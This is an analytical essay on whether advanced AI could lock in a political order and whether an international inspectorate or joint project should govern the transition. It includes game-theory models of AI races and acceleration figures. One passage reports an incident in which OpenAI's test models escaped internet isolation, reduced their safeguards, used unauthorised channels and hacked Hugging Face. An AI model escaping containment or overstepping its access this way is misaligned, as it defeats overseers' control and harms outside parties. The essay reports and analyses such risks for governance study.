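# Lock-in and the case for a central international body during the transition to advanced AI

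## What lock-in is and why an international body is proposed

Some researchers believe that advanced AI could settle who holds political power for a very long time. If they are right, the years in which states and companies build the technology are unusually important, which raises the question of whether one international body should manage the transition. Proposals for such a body range from a small inspectorate to a laboratory jointly owned by several governments. Critics reply that an organisation strong enough to manage the transition could itself become a power that nobody can remove.

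Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in virtually every domain. Much of the argument depends on how quickly superintelligence might follow AGI. AI research is itself cognitive work, so systems that do it well could help design better systems, which would do it better still. Researchers call very fast progress of this kind an intelligence explosion. Its main physical input would be compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. A state or company that emerged from an intelligence explosion well ahead of everyone else might hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and power large enough to let it dominate the world.

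Lock-in is an event after which an important and previously uncertain feature of the long-run future is very unlikely to change. For example, if a government replaced its police, army and civil service with AI systems that held firmly to the ruling party's doctrine, the doctrine would stay in force after the founder died and the ministers retired, because no official would remain who could lose faith in it. Ordinary dictatorships, even long ones, are not locked in to this degree, because generals defect and heirs change course.

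### The case as a chain of four claims

The argument from lock-in to an international body has four links:

1. AI may make lasting control feasible.
2. Rivalry over AI makes a hasty or violent outcome more likely.
3. Cooperation lowers that risk.
4. Cooperation needs an organisation.

Any of the four claims could be false even if the others are true. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all four together about a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

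*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes several mechanisms that could make control last. Regimes today can't be sure their supporters will stay loyal, but AI systems with permanent values would remove that uncertainty. Religious practices and political institutions have survived for centuries partly because people can store and copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged. Advanced AI might also let people make commitments that bind indefinitely. A global government would face no competition from other states, so its constitution could last for an extremely long time.

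These arguments rest on proposed mechanisms, and nobody has observed a case of lock-in. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* lists lock-in among the weakest points of the writer's larger argument, which depends on it, and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". His doubt concerns societies that stay stable for billions of years. The case for an international body needs only a political order that nobody could change for a few centuries, which would be reason enough to care who sets it up. Even this weaker claim would fail if AI systems' values drifted as developers retrained and replaced the systems, or if rulers never trusted machines with the final say.

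The claim about rivalry concerns a race, in which each side moves faster and takes more risk than it would if its rival held back. A laboratory might skip a month of safety tests because it could lose the lead in that time. A state that sees its rival approaching a decisive strategic advantage might sabotage the rival's data centres, or go to war, while it still can. But a leader with a wide enough margin can be careful without being overtaken. Some of the haste may also come from domestic competition, since two companies in one country will push each other to move faster whatever their government has agreed abroad. Rivalry may also do some good, because several developers of similar strength can stop any one of them from dominating the rest.

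Whether cooperation lowers the risk depends on who joins and whether they keep their word. An agreement that slows honest parties but lets a cheater pull ahead could lead to the domination it was meant to prevent. Even if a few great powers kept their agreement, they might use their joint lead to shut everyone else out.

States can also cooperate without a standing organisation, through bilateral treaties, hotlines and parallel national laws. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility of "treaty bots", AI systems that a third party would supply to verifiably enforce an agreement between two others. Such a system would automate part of an inspectorate's work, though both sides would still have to trust whoever built it. The ability to make commitments binding in this way would support the claim that lasting control is feasible, but weaken the claim that cooperation needs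 an organisation.

Someone who thinks lasting control is far-fetched may still want an international body because they fear war or a disastrous accident. Lock-in raises the further concern that people might have no later chance to correct a mistake. This concern applies to the body's own constitution as much as to a dictator's actions.

### Four things such a body might do

In this debate, a central body is a single international organisation with a defined role in governing advanced AI. Proposals differ most over that role, which might be to inspect, limit, build or convene, and some combine these functions.

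Inspectors check facts, such as how much compute a data centre contains, what its owner runs on it, and whether a developer has declared all of its large training runs. A pure inspectorate doesn't make the rules; states write them, and the inspectors report whether states and companies have kept them.

The body might limit AI development by capping the compute that any developer may use to train a single model, or by forbidding a class of system until its makers can show that it is safe. Making such rules takes more authority than inspection, because states would have to accept decisions that they had voted against or had not foreseen when they signed the agreement.

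Building means developing the technology in a joint project that several governments fund, oversee and own. Members would then have no reason to race one another, although they might still race outsiders.

Convening means bringing governments and scientists together to compare evidence and negotiate. A body that only convenes cannot compel governments to do anything, so they give up little by joining.

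These functions address different parts of the problem. Inspection helps when states would keep an agreement if they could see that their rivals were keeping it too. Limits address haste directly, provided that someone can check compliance. A joint project addresses rivalry itself, but it concentrates the most powerful technology in a single organisation, which is close to the situation where lock-in looks easiest. Convening can help states that misjudge one another's progress or intentions, but it does much less for states that understand each other well and still want to win.

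### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Organisations of this kind take years to set up, so it matters how soon AI could greatly speed up its own development. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated this horizon at around 110 minutes for models such as OpenAI's o3, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human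 Work* (2026), which relays an account in The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months.

METR also tested the models on tasks that call for judgement, and they did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion because choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like a coding problem with a checkable answer.

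The laboratories' own figures show the same unevenness. On 6 September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that the success rate of agents working alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

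OpenAI's agents still fail more than half the time on jobs of a few hours inside the company, while the best models manage week-long tasks in METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this gap is widening and that it shows benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He is probably right that they overstate it now. It is harder to tell whether the gap is widening, because OpenAI's researchers may give the agents harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate.

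The most detailed outside assessment of an AI laboratory is METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026, and the blogger thezvi quotes its conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors). METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI use in research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

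This acceleration is not self-sustaining, which would require each gain in AI's research ability to bring the next gain sooner without people doing the decisive work. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance and much less from autonomous contributions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), read METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Users of the company's strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If capabilities improved only twice as fast, then either those ratings were far too high or much of the extra work was delayed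 elsewhere.

Data from OpenAI suggest a smaller change. The company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows frontier models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, the research institute that created the index, estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but the increase appears to be far less than a doubling.

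Still, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, although it had little confidence in that assessment. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. METR also thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

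A more concrete warning came on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, its models had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broken into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributed the attack mainly to a highly capable, unreleased research model. The models had reduced safeguards, communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited flaws in shared infrastructure. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

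The incident shows that a leading developer could lose control of its own systems during a test, although it involved no struggle between states and nothing like lock-in. It also raises the question of who gets to investigate afterwards. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic gave METR much wider access but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In both cases the company under examination decided how much the public would learn. A national regulator with a legal right of entry could change that without a treaty, but it could not enter a laboratory in a rival country on its own authority. Proposals for an international inspectorate are meant to fill this gap.

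## How advanced AI could make a political order permanent

The fullest defence of the claim that AI could make lasting control feasible is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper argues that AGI would let people build institutions that competently and faithfully pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, far longer than the case for an international body requires.

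### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

Under their version of the definition, there is notable uncertainty about the feature before the event, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has a non-trivial probability. Suppose a well-informed observer gives each of five rival constitutions a 20% chance of governing the world in the year 3000. If a war then raises the probability for the victor's constitution to 95%, the war was a lock-in event. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course, but who still treats things like the weather as random.

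In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord had instead called a feature locked in when it is almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this wording because whether a change is possible depends on who would make it. For example, AI guards built to dislike a reform could in some sense carry it out, but they never will. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's own definition does not distinguish a junta's hasty decree from the considered view of a society that has debated for centuries and would still listen to a good argument. It also has no sharp boundary, because nobody has said how much uncertainty must disappear.

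### Why past regimes did not last

Rulers age and die, and each succession can bring someone with different ideas to power. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But *AGI and Lock-in* also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators apparently lose power for reasons other than aging, so longer lives alone would do little to make regimes last.

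War can also end a regime. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire fell to Spanish invaders and their local allies after about a century. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without attacking it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government would have no outside states that could defeat it or show its members a better life.

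Some rebellions succeed because soldiers and police join them or stand aside. A loyal AI force would do neither, so rebels could win only by overpowering machines that the regime could manufacture in large numbers.

New technology has also changed what people value. Farming drew people into larger settlements, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would end if people had already invented everything important, a condition called technological maturity. They might become much less important long before then if one coalition were so far ahead that no single invention could help a weak faction overtake it.

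### Preserving a set of values

A constitution's text alone can't keep its meaning the same for a thousand years, because its drafters won't be there to answer new questions. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible, for example, what they would have thought about a technology they never imagined. A government with AGI could train a system to understand the constitution, test the system on thousands of borderline cases until the drafters were satisfied with its answers, and preserve it for later questions. Will MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever the meaning of the US Constitution was in doubt.

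Engineers already know how to keep such a record intact, by making several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in a given year, and the keepers compare and repair the copies at the end of the year. With three copies, they lose the original only if at least two go wrong in the same year:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

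With five copies, at least three must go wrong together, and the chance of that falls to about 0.001%. A single copy has about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years, three copies have about a 74% chance, and five have about a 99% chance. With eleven copies, the risk of loss over a million years would be roughly 0.04%.

Computers can protect calculations in the same way, by running each step on several machines and accepting the most common answer. The error rate falls exponentially with the number of machines, so protecting a calculation of *w* steps takes only on the order of *w* × log *w* steps in total.

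All these figures assume that the copies fail independently. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance each year of an event that corrupts every copy at once. Five copies then have about a 0.101% chance of failing each year, a hundred times the earlier figure, and their chance of lasting a thousand years drops from 99% to 36%. A million copies would do hardly any better. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that failures would not be independent in large-scale damage such as a meteor strike, and they would spread the copies around the world. But distance doesn't help if the fault lies in the values themselves. Majority voting, which removes random errors, doesn't help either, because identical minds that meet the same persuasive argument will probably respond in the same way, and a flaw that training left in the original will be in every backup.

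### Acting on the values without drift

An institution that has preserved its values must still get AI systems to act on them. Making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that lock-in requires solving only a comparatively easy version. Human-level systems would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. A dominant institution could ban rival systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods to check its own. And its founders might accept AI systems whose values were merely close to theirs, since the alternative is entrusting those values to many generations of human successors.

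Even a well-aligned system might drift, because it has to learn about the world to act competently, and learning could change its values as it sometimes changes people's. The institution could often reset its systems to a state it had already tested. For a hard decision, it could run several copies of the original system, present the evidence to each in a different order, and check whether they agreed. Less experienced copies could supervise the ones that had learned more and report any whose values seemed to have changed. If an argument kept destabilizing the systems' values, the institution could block their access to it, and in the extreme case it could halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

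The authors are less sure of this step than of the rest. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They are most confident about an order that lasts millions of years on Earth, because such an order could simply stagnate.

### Preventing disruption

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that the institution could also defend itself, assuming that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. Many separate sites could each hold everything it needed to rebuild, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy it. To guard against attack, it would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, establishing a comparable power, or escaping into space to establish one there.

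They also consider whether the institution could assign an AI system to watch every person all the time. In 2022, renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour, and together the chips probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Two decades at the slow end of that range would reduce the cost to about $19 trillion a year, and one decade at the fast end would reduce it to about $2.3 trillion. AGI might also make the world much richer. The cost looks like a temporary obstacle, and the institution might not need to watch people that closely.

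The steps depend on each other more than they appear to in this account. Stagnation is the surest protection against drift, but an institution can safely stop improving its technology only if nobody else can improve theirs, so it must dominate the world first.

### The first AGI project as a world government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe how such dominance could arise without anyone intending it. Whoever builds the first AGI must decide whose instructions it follows. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say, including over later changes to the AGI's rules. If alignment works, the board then controls the AGI and the more capable systems it helps build.

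A large enough intelligence explosion would turn this control into a decisive strategic advantage. The project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army of machines very quickly, disarm other states without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. It could choose to hand power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

Whether advanced AI could make a political order permanent depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how far it goes, and how concentrated it is in one project. If a project leads its rivals by six months and capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable as they are. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead amounts to thirteen doublings, which makes the leader about 8,000 times as capable. The advantage would be brief if progress soon hit a limit, because the followers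 would reach the same limit six months later. It would also be weaker if the leader relied on outside firms for chips or data, since those firms could refuse to supply it. MacAskill and Hadshar say that nobody yet knows how fast, far-reaching or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be.

The type of project also affects how likely it is to become a world government. A private company is the least likely to, because its own government starts with far more force and can take the company over. Other countries could try to check a national project by demanding the model's weights (the learned numbers that define a trained model) and threatening war or withholding components needed to make chips until they received them. A coalition of states would be harder to resist, since it might contain the whole chip supply chain and leave few powerful countries outside.

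MacAskill and Hadshar still think the world-government scenario makes a coalition more desirable, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. They would also make the arrangement explicitly temporary. They hold these views weakly, and Forethought published the note as work in progress. If they are right, a joint project would be more likely than a national one to end up ruling the world, but less likely to rule it as a dictatorship.

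### Lasting effects without a single ruler

Political arrangements could also become very hard to change in a world with many governments. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill looks for events that could easily have gone differently, would affect the future for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and would predictably make it better or worse. In one variant of the treaty bot, two countries would build all their military and police AI systems to obey the treaty, and each would check the other's systems.

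Private choices could also make a political order permanent. People who stopped ageing could keep their wealth, office and opinions indefinitely. Parents might design their children, and companies their AI systems, to share the prevailing moral views, which would remove the fresh generations that MacAskill thinks moral progress may need. People who could edit their own minds might make their faith or party loyalty unshakeable, perhaps under pressure from their neighbours. Existing borders could also last if territory became far easier to defend than to seize. MacAskill thinks this might happen in space, where the first groups to settle other star systems could keep them.

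He also argues that a ruler needn't start with the means of permanent control. A world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on, which he calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this works depends on how the risk of losing power changes from one stage to the next. A regime with a 10% risk at every stage has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or just over 10,000 years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the chance of surviving ten stages is about 81%, and further stages hardly reduce it.

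MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. He thinks events within a few decades will determine a good part of how well things eventually turn out. The estimate is his personal judgement, and several of the routes to lock-in he describes assume technologies that may never work.

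### Objections

*AGI and Lock-in* claims only that stable institutions are feasible, and it acknowledges that almost nobody might want to build one that they couldn't later change. But it also points out that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. Holden Karnofsky reasons similarly in his Cold Takes essay on the weak points of his own argument. He says an open society would face the temptation repeatedly, while a few years under rulers who wanted lock-in could be enough to bring it about. This reasoning is persuasive if the yearly chance stays fixed. A society could keep reducing that chance by strengthening its safeguards, though safeguards that worked forever would themselves be a kind of lock-in.

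Those in power might also choose to remain open to change. MacAskill grants that even a world dictator could later give up power or think hard about his values. MacAskill doesn't expect this, because people who seize power are more likely than average to be narcissistic or sadistic, and because nobody could make a dictator answer an opposing argument. These reasons apply much less to an elected coalition.

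If alignment proves impossible, nobody can build the loyal institution that the argument describes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that the alternative is probably a world ruled by misaligned AI systems, which would also be a lasting change. Their reply holds only if misaligned systems would seek power and get it. Supporters of that claim often appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to want the same means, such as resources and control. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad examines the leading defences of this idea and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument from power-seeking. If he is right, AI systems could be too unreliable to preserve a regime without seeking the power to replace it.

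Competition between societies may also keep the world changing. Karnofsky thinks technology could remove most sources of instability, but that this one seems the least likely to go. Even if a government completely controls its own people, another government can still attack it. He thinks this competition might end if a lead of a few months in AI became equivalent to centuries of scientific progress, if the great powers divided up space, or if defenders gained a permanent advantage. If none of these happened, constant military competition could still produce a predictable future, dominated by whoever was most aggressive and hard-working.

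In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson rejects a different step. He argues that immortality gives a mind neither stable values nor control of the world. Cities, firms and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but it degrades over time. He also doubts that one AI project could suddenly leap far ahead of everyone else, which he takes to be the only scenario in the book that could produce a permanent ruler.

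Finnveden and his co-authors can answer the point about immortality, because their institution relies on resets, supervision and repeated tests as well as on long life, and no city or firm can restore its staff to an earlier state. Their answer on software is weaker. Programs usually rot because the machines and programs around them change, and an institution could prevent that only by controlling its surroundings. That again requires dominance, so Hanson's doubt about a sudden leap is the more damaging of his objections. But the treaties and private choices that MacAskill describes don't require one project to leap ahead, and his 2025 essay discusses them at length.

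Historical research gives further grounds for scepticism. *The scope of longtermism*, by Thorstad, draws on studies of past events that find surprisingly few lasting effects. Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas. Possible exceptions include lower trust in the African regions that the slave trade hit hardest, but other researchers dispute many of them. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) also challenges MacAskill's view that societies are typically malleable at first and rigid later.

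MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while and then settles. The effects of past events faded in a world where rulers died, soldiers defected and neighbours invaded, so their fading is weak evidence about a world without those things.

This reply doesn't address Thorstad's second point, which is that people are bad at predicting whether an action will help or harm the distant future, and that the good and bad possibilities may largely cancel out. Even now, it is hard to say whether Rome's destruction of Carthage was for the best. An international body set up this decade might have lasting effects that its founders would have hated. This problem is less severe for a body with a narrow task, such as preventing a global dictatorship, because there are strong reasons to expect a dictatorship to be bad.

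### When people might want stability

Some features of society may deserve to last. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions basic human rights, democratic decision-making and a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. A group that wanted later generations to decide for themselves might still want to make their freedom to do so permanent. The paper suggests an institution that resists every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argued that locking in today's best guesses about the ideal future could make errors permanent before anyone noticed them.

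Hanson thinks this kind of protection is itself dangerous. MacAskill proposed that the world keep its options open for a long period of reflection, and that international rules stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations could also end it, and he guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under competition. His objection applies even to a weapons ban that almost everyone supports. Inspectors would need a lasting right to enter any facility in any country, and a later government that gained control of the inspectorate could use that right against its opponents.

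## Why states race and what an agreement would change

Two governments can understand the dangers of a race, prefer to avoid one, and still race. Whether they do depends largely on how bad each thinks a catastrophe would be compared with losing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when states would race and when an agreement could stop them.

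### An illustration with two states

The numbers in this game are illustrative, not estimates. Two equally matched states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause until they can proceed safely. A state scores 1 if it gets there first without a catastrophe, and 0 if its rival does. If there is a catastrophe, such as humans losing control of the technology, both states score −C. Each state that races adds an independent 15% risk of catastrophe. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, for an expected score of 0.5. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe.

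If both race, they avoid catastrophe with a probability of 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, and each then has an even chance of winning. A state can therefore expect these scores:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| State races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.361 − 0.2775C |

An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice. Against a rival that pauses, racing pays if 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, which means that C is below about 2.33. Against a rival that races, racing pays if C is below about 2.83. There are three possibilities:

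- If C is below 2.33, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so mutual racing is the only stable outcome.
- If C is between 2.33 and 2.83, each state does better by copying the other, so mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable.
- If C is above 2.83, each state does better by pausing whatever the other does.

Both states always prefer mutual pausing to mutual racing, since pausing gives each a payoff of 0.5 and racing gives 0.361 even when a catastrophe adds no extra loss. When C is below 2.33, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice is to race even though both would be better off if both paused. When C is between 2.33 and 2.83, they are in a trust dilemma, in which each side will pause if it expects the other to.

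C measures how much worse a government considers catastrophe than defeat, so a government that considered foreign domination as bad as extinction would set C at 0 and race. The thresholds depend heavily on the risk. If each racer added a 5% risk, they would rise to 9 and 9.5, while a 30% risk would lower them to about 0.67 and 1.17.

### What an agreement would do

A promise to pause is worth little when C is below 2.33. At C = 1, a state that keeps its promise expects 0.5, while one that cheats alone expects 0.7. An agreement would have to make cheating less attractive, for example with a penalty of more than 0.2. Inspectors could also deter cheating if they caught it early enough for the other state to join the race, because the cheater's expected score would then fall to about 0.08. At C = 1, a one-in-three chance of catching it in time would be enough. At C = 0, the chance would have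 to be about 72%.

In a trust dilemma, states need reassurance more than punishment. At C = 2.5, for example, a state should pause if it is at least 63% confident that its rival will pause too. Inspectors could give it that confidence, though a false alarm could destroy it.

States that both put C above 2.83 don't need an agreement to stop them racing, but they may disagree about the danger. If one state puts C at 1 and the other puts it at 4, the first will race and the second will pause. The cautious state then expects a payoff of −0.6, compared with 0.5 if both had paused. A body that brought scientists together to examine the evidence might help more in this case than one with inspectors, if governments believed the scientists.

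### Knowing too much about a rival

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the earliest formal model of such a race. In the model, several teams with given levels of capability compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how many precautions to take, and taking fewer lets it go faster. The model also fits other technologies if the first developer gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and can gain speed by giving up safety, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI race*.

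*Racing to the precipice* concludes that more teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if success depends more on taking risks than on skill. A less expected result is that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another. One possible explanation is that a team that knows it is level with its rival can see that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

International inspectors who reported exactly how far each state had got might encourage states to race faster. But each team in the model chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to what the others do, so the model includes the risk that information leads a team to neglect safety but leaves out its use in catching cheats.

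*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines how uncertainty about rivals' unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when competitors are nearly level, and that a pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage over the loser. It cites the 2024 paper, among other work, in support of both findings.

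### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each decide whether to race or to observe a moratorium on superintelligence. They also assume a 15% risk from racing. They base this figure on expert surveys, in which median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5% but many researchers give at least a 10% chance to some catastrophic outcome. The states' choices lead to four "strategic worlds":

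- In Safe Harmony, both states fear a catastrophe enough to pause.
- In Preemption, both race, because each fears a rival's victory more.
- In Trust, each will pause only if it expects the other to.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Their trust world is much wider than the band between 2.33 and 2.83 in the illustration above. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas make mutual racing the only stable outcome when C is below about 1.6, and a state will pause alone only when C is above about 8.9. (These figures use the lower of the two uncertainty levels they plot.) The difference comes mainly from their assumption that only the winner's precautions affect the risk. If a rival is already racing, a state has little reason to hold back alone, because joining in raises the risk only from about 12% to 15%, whereas in the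 illustration a second racer nearly doubles it.

Subversion can arise only when the states are unequal. If C is 2 and the frontrunner would have an 88% chance of winning when both states choose the same policy, then under the same settings the frontrunner does better by pausing, whatever the laggard does. The laggard then does better by racing, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to about 38%. A safety-minded leader that slows down could therefore give a less careful rival a better chance of winning. An agreement would have to offer the laggard something in return for not racing, or penalize it if it does.

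In this model, greater technological uncertainty makes pausing more attractive. The uncertainty affects how much racing improves a state's chances of winning. Roussel and colleagues interpret it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations one of the states always wins. Their "moratorium" is also closer to careful development than to a complete halt, since a state that pauses can still win.

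The paper, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, also argues that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would bring a moratorium closer. Its evidence includes open letters, American polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. This evidence shows concern, but it doesn't show how much military or economic advantage a government would give up, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that the states in its analysis decide only once, and that more competitors would probably leave less room for a moratorium.

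### Racing and pacing over time

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can adjust their speed as they go. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

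At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero and a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more advanced firm stays within the level that safety research can handle. Beyond that level, both firms face a risk that stays the same or rises as the more advanced firm moves further past it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

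Racing means always going at full speed. In the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may slow down or stop to let it. Once the firms are level, they go at full speed until they reach the safe limit, then advance together at the speed of safety research.

The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. To calculate it, they work out what the firms would earn by racing forever from the edge of safety, then find the constant rate of disaster that would give the same result. They compare it with two cutoffs:

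lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum development speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. This looks like the low-C region of the two-state game, but here both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they wouldn't want an agreement to slow down. Pressure to slow down would have to come from governments or others who would bear losses that the firms ignore.

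Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the firms generally prefer pacing. But neither firm can bring it about by slowing down on its own. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down temporarily against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not, because even a firm whose rival always races gains by slowing down temporarily.

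Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But when the risk grows in proportion to the gap, a racing equilibrium can persist even if safety research is almost as fast as the maximum speed of development. An agreement that would have worked earlier may also fail if the leader is already far enough beyond the safe limit. The leader will then race forever, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up.

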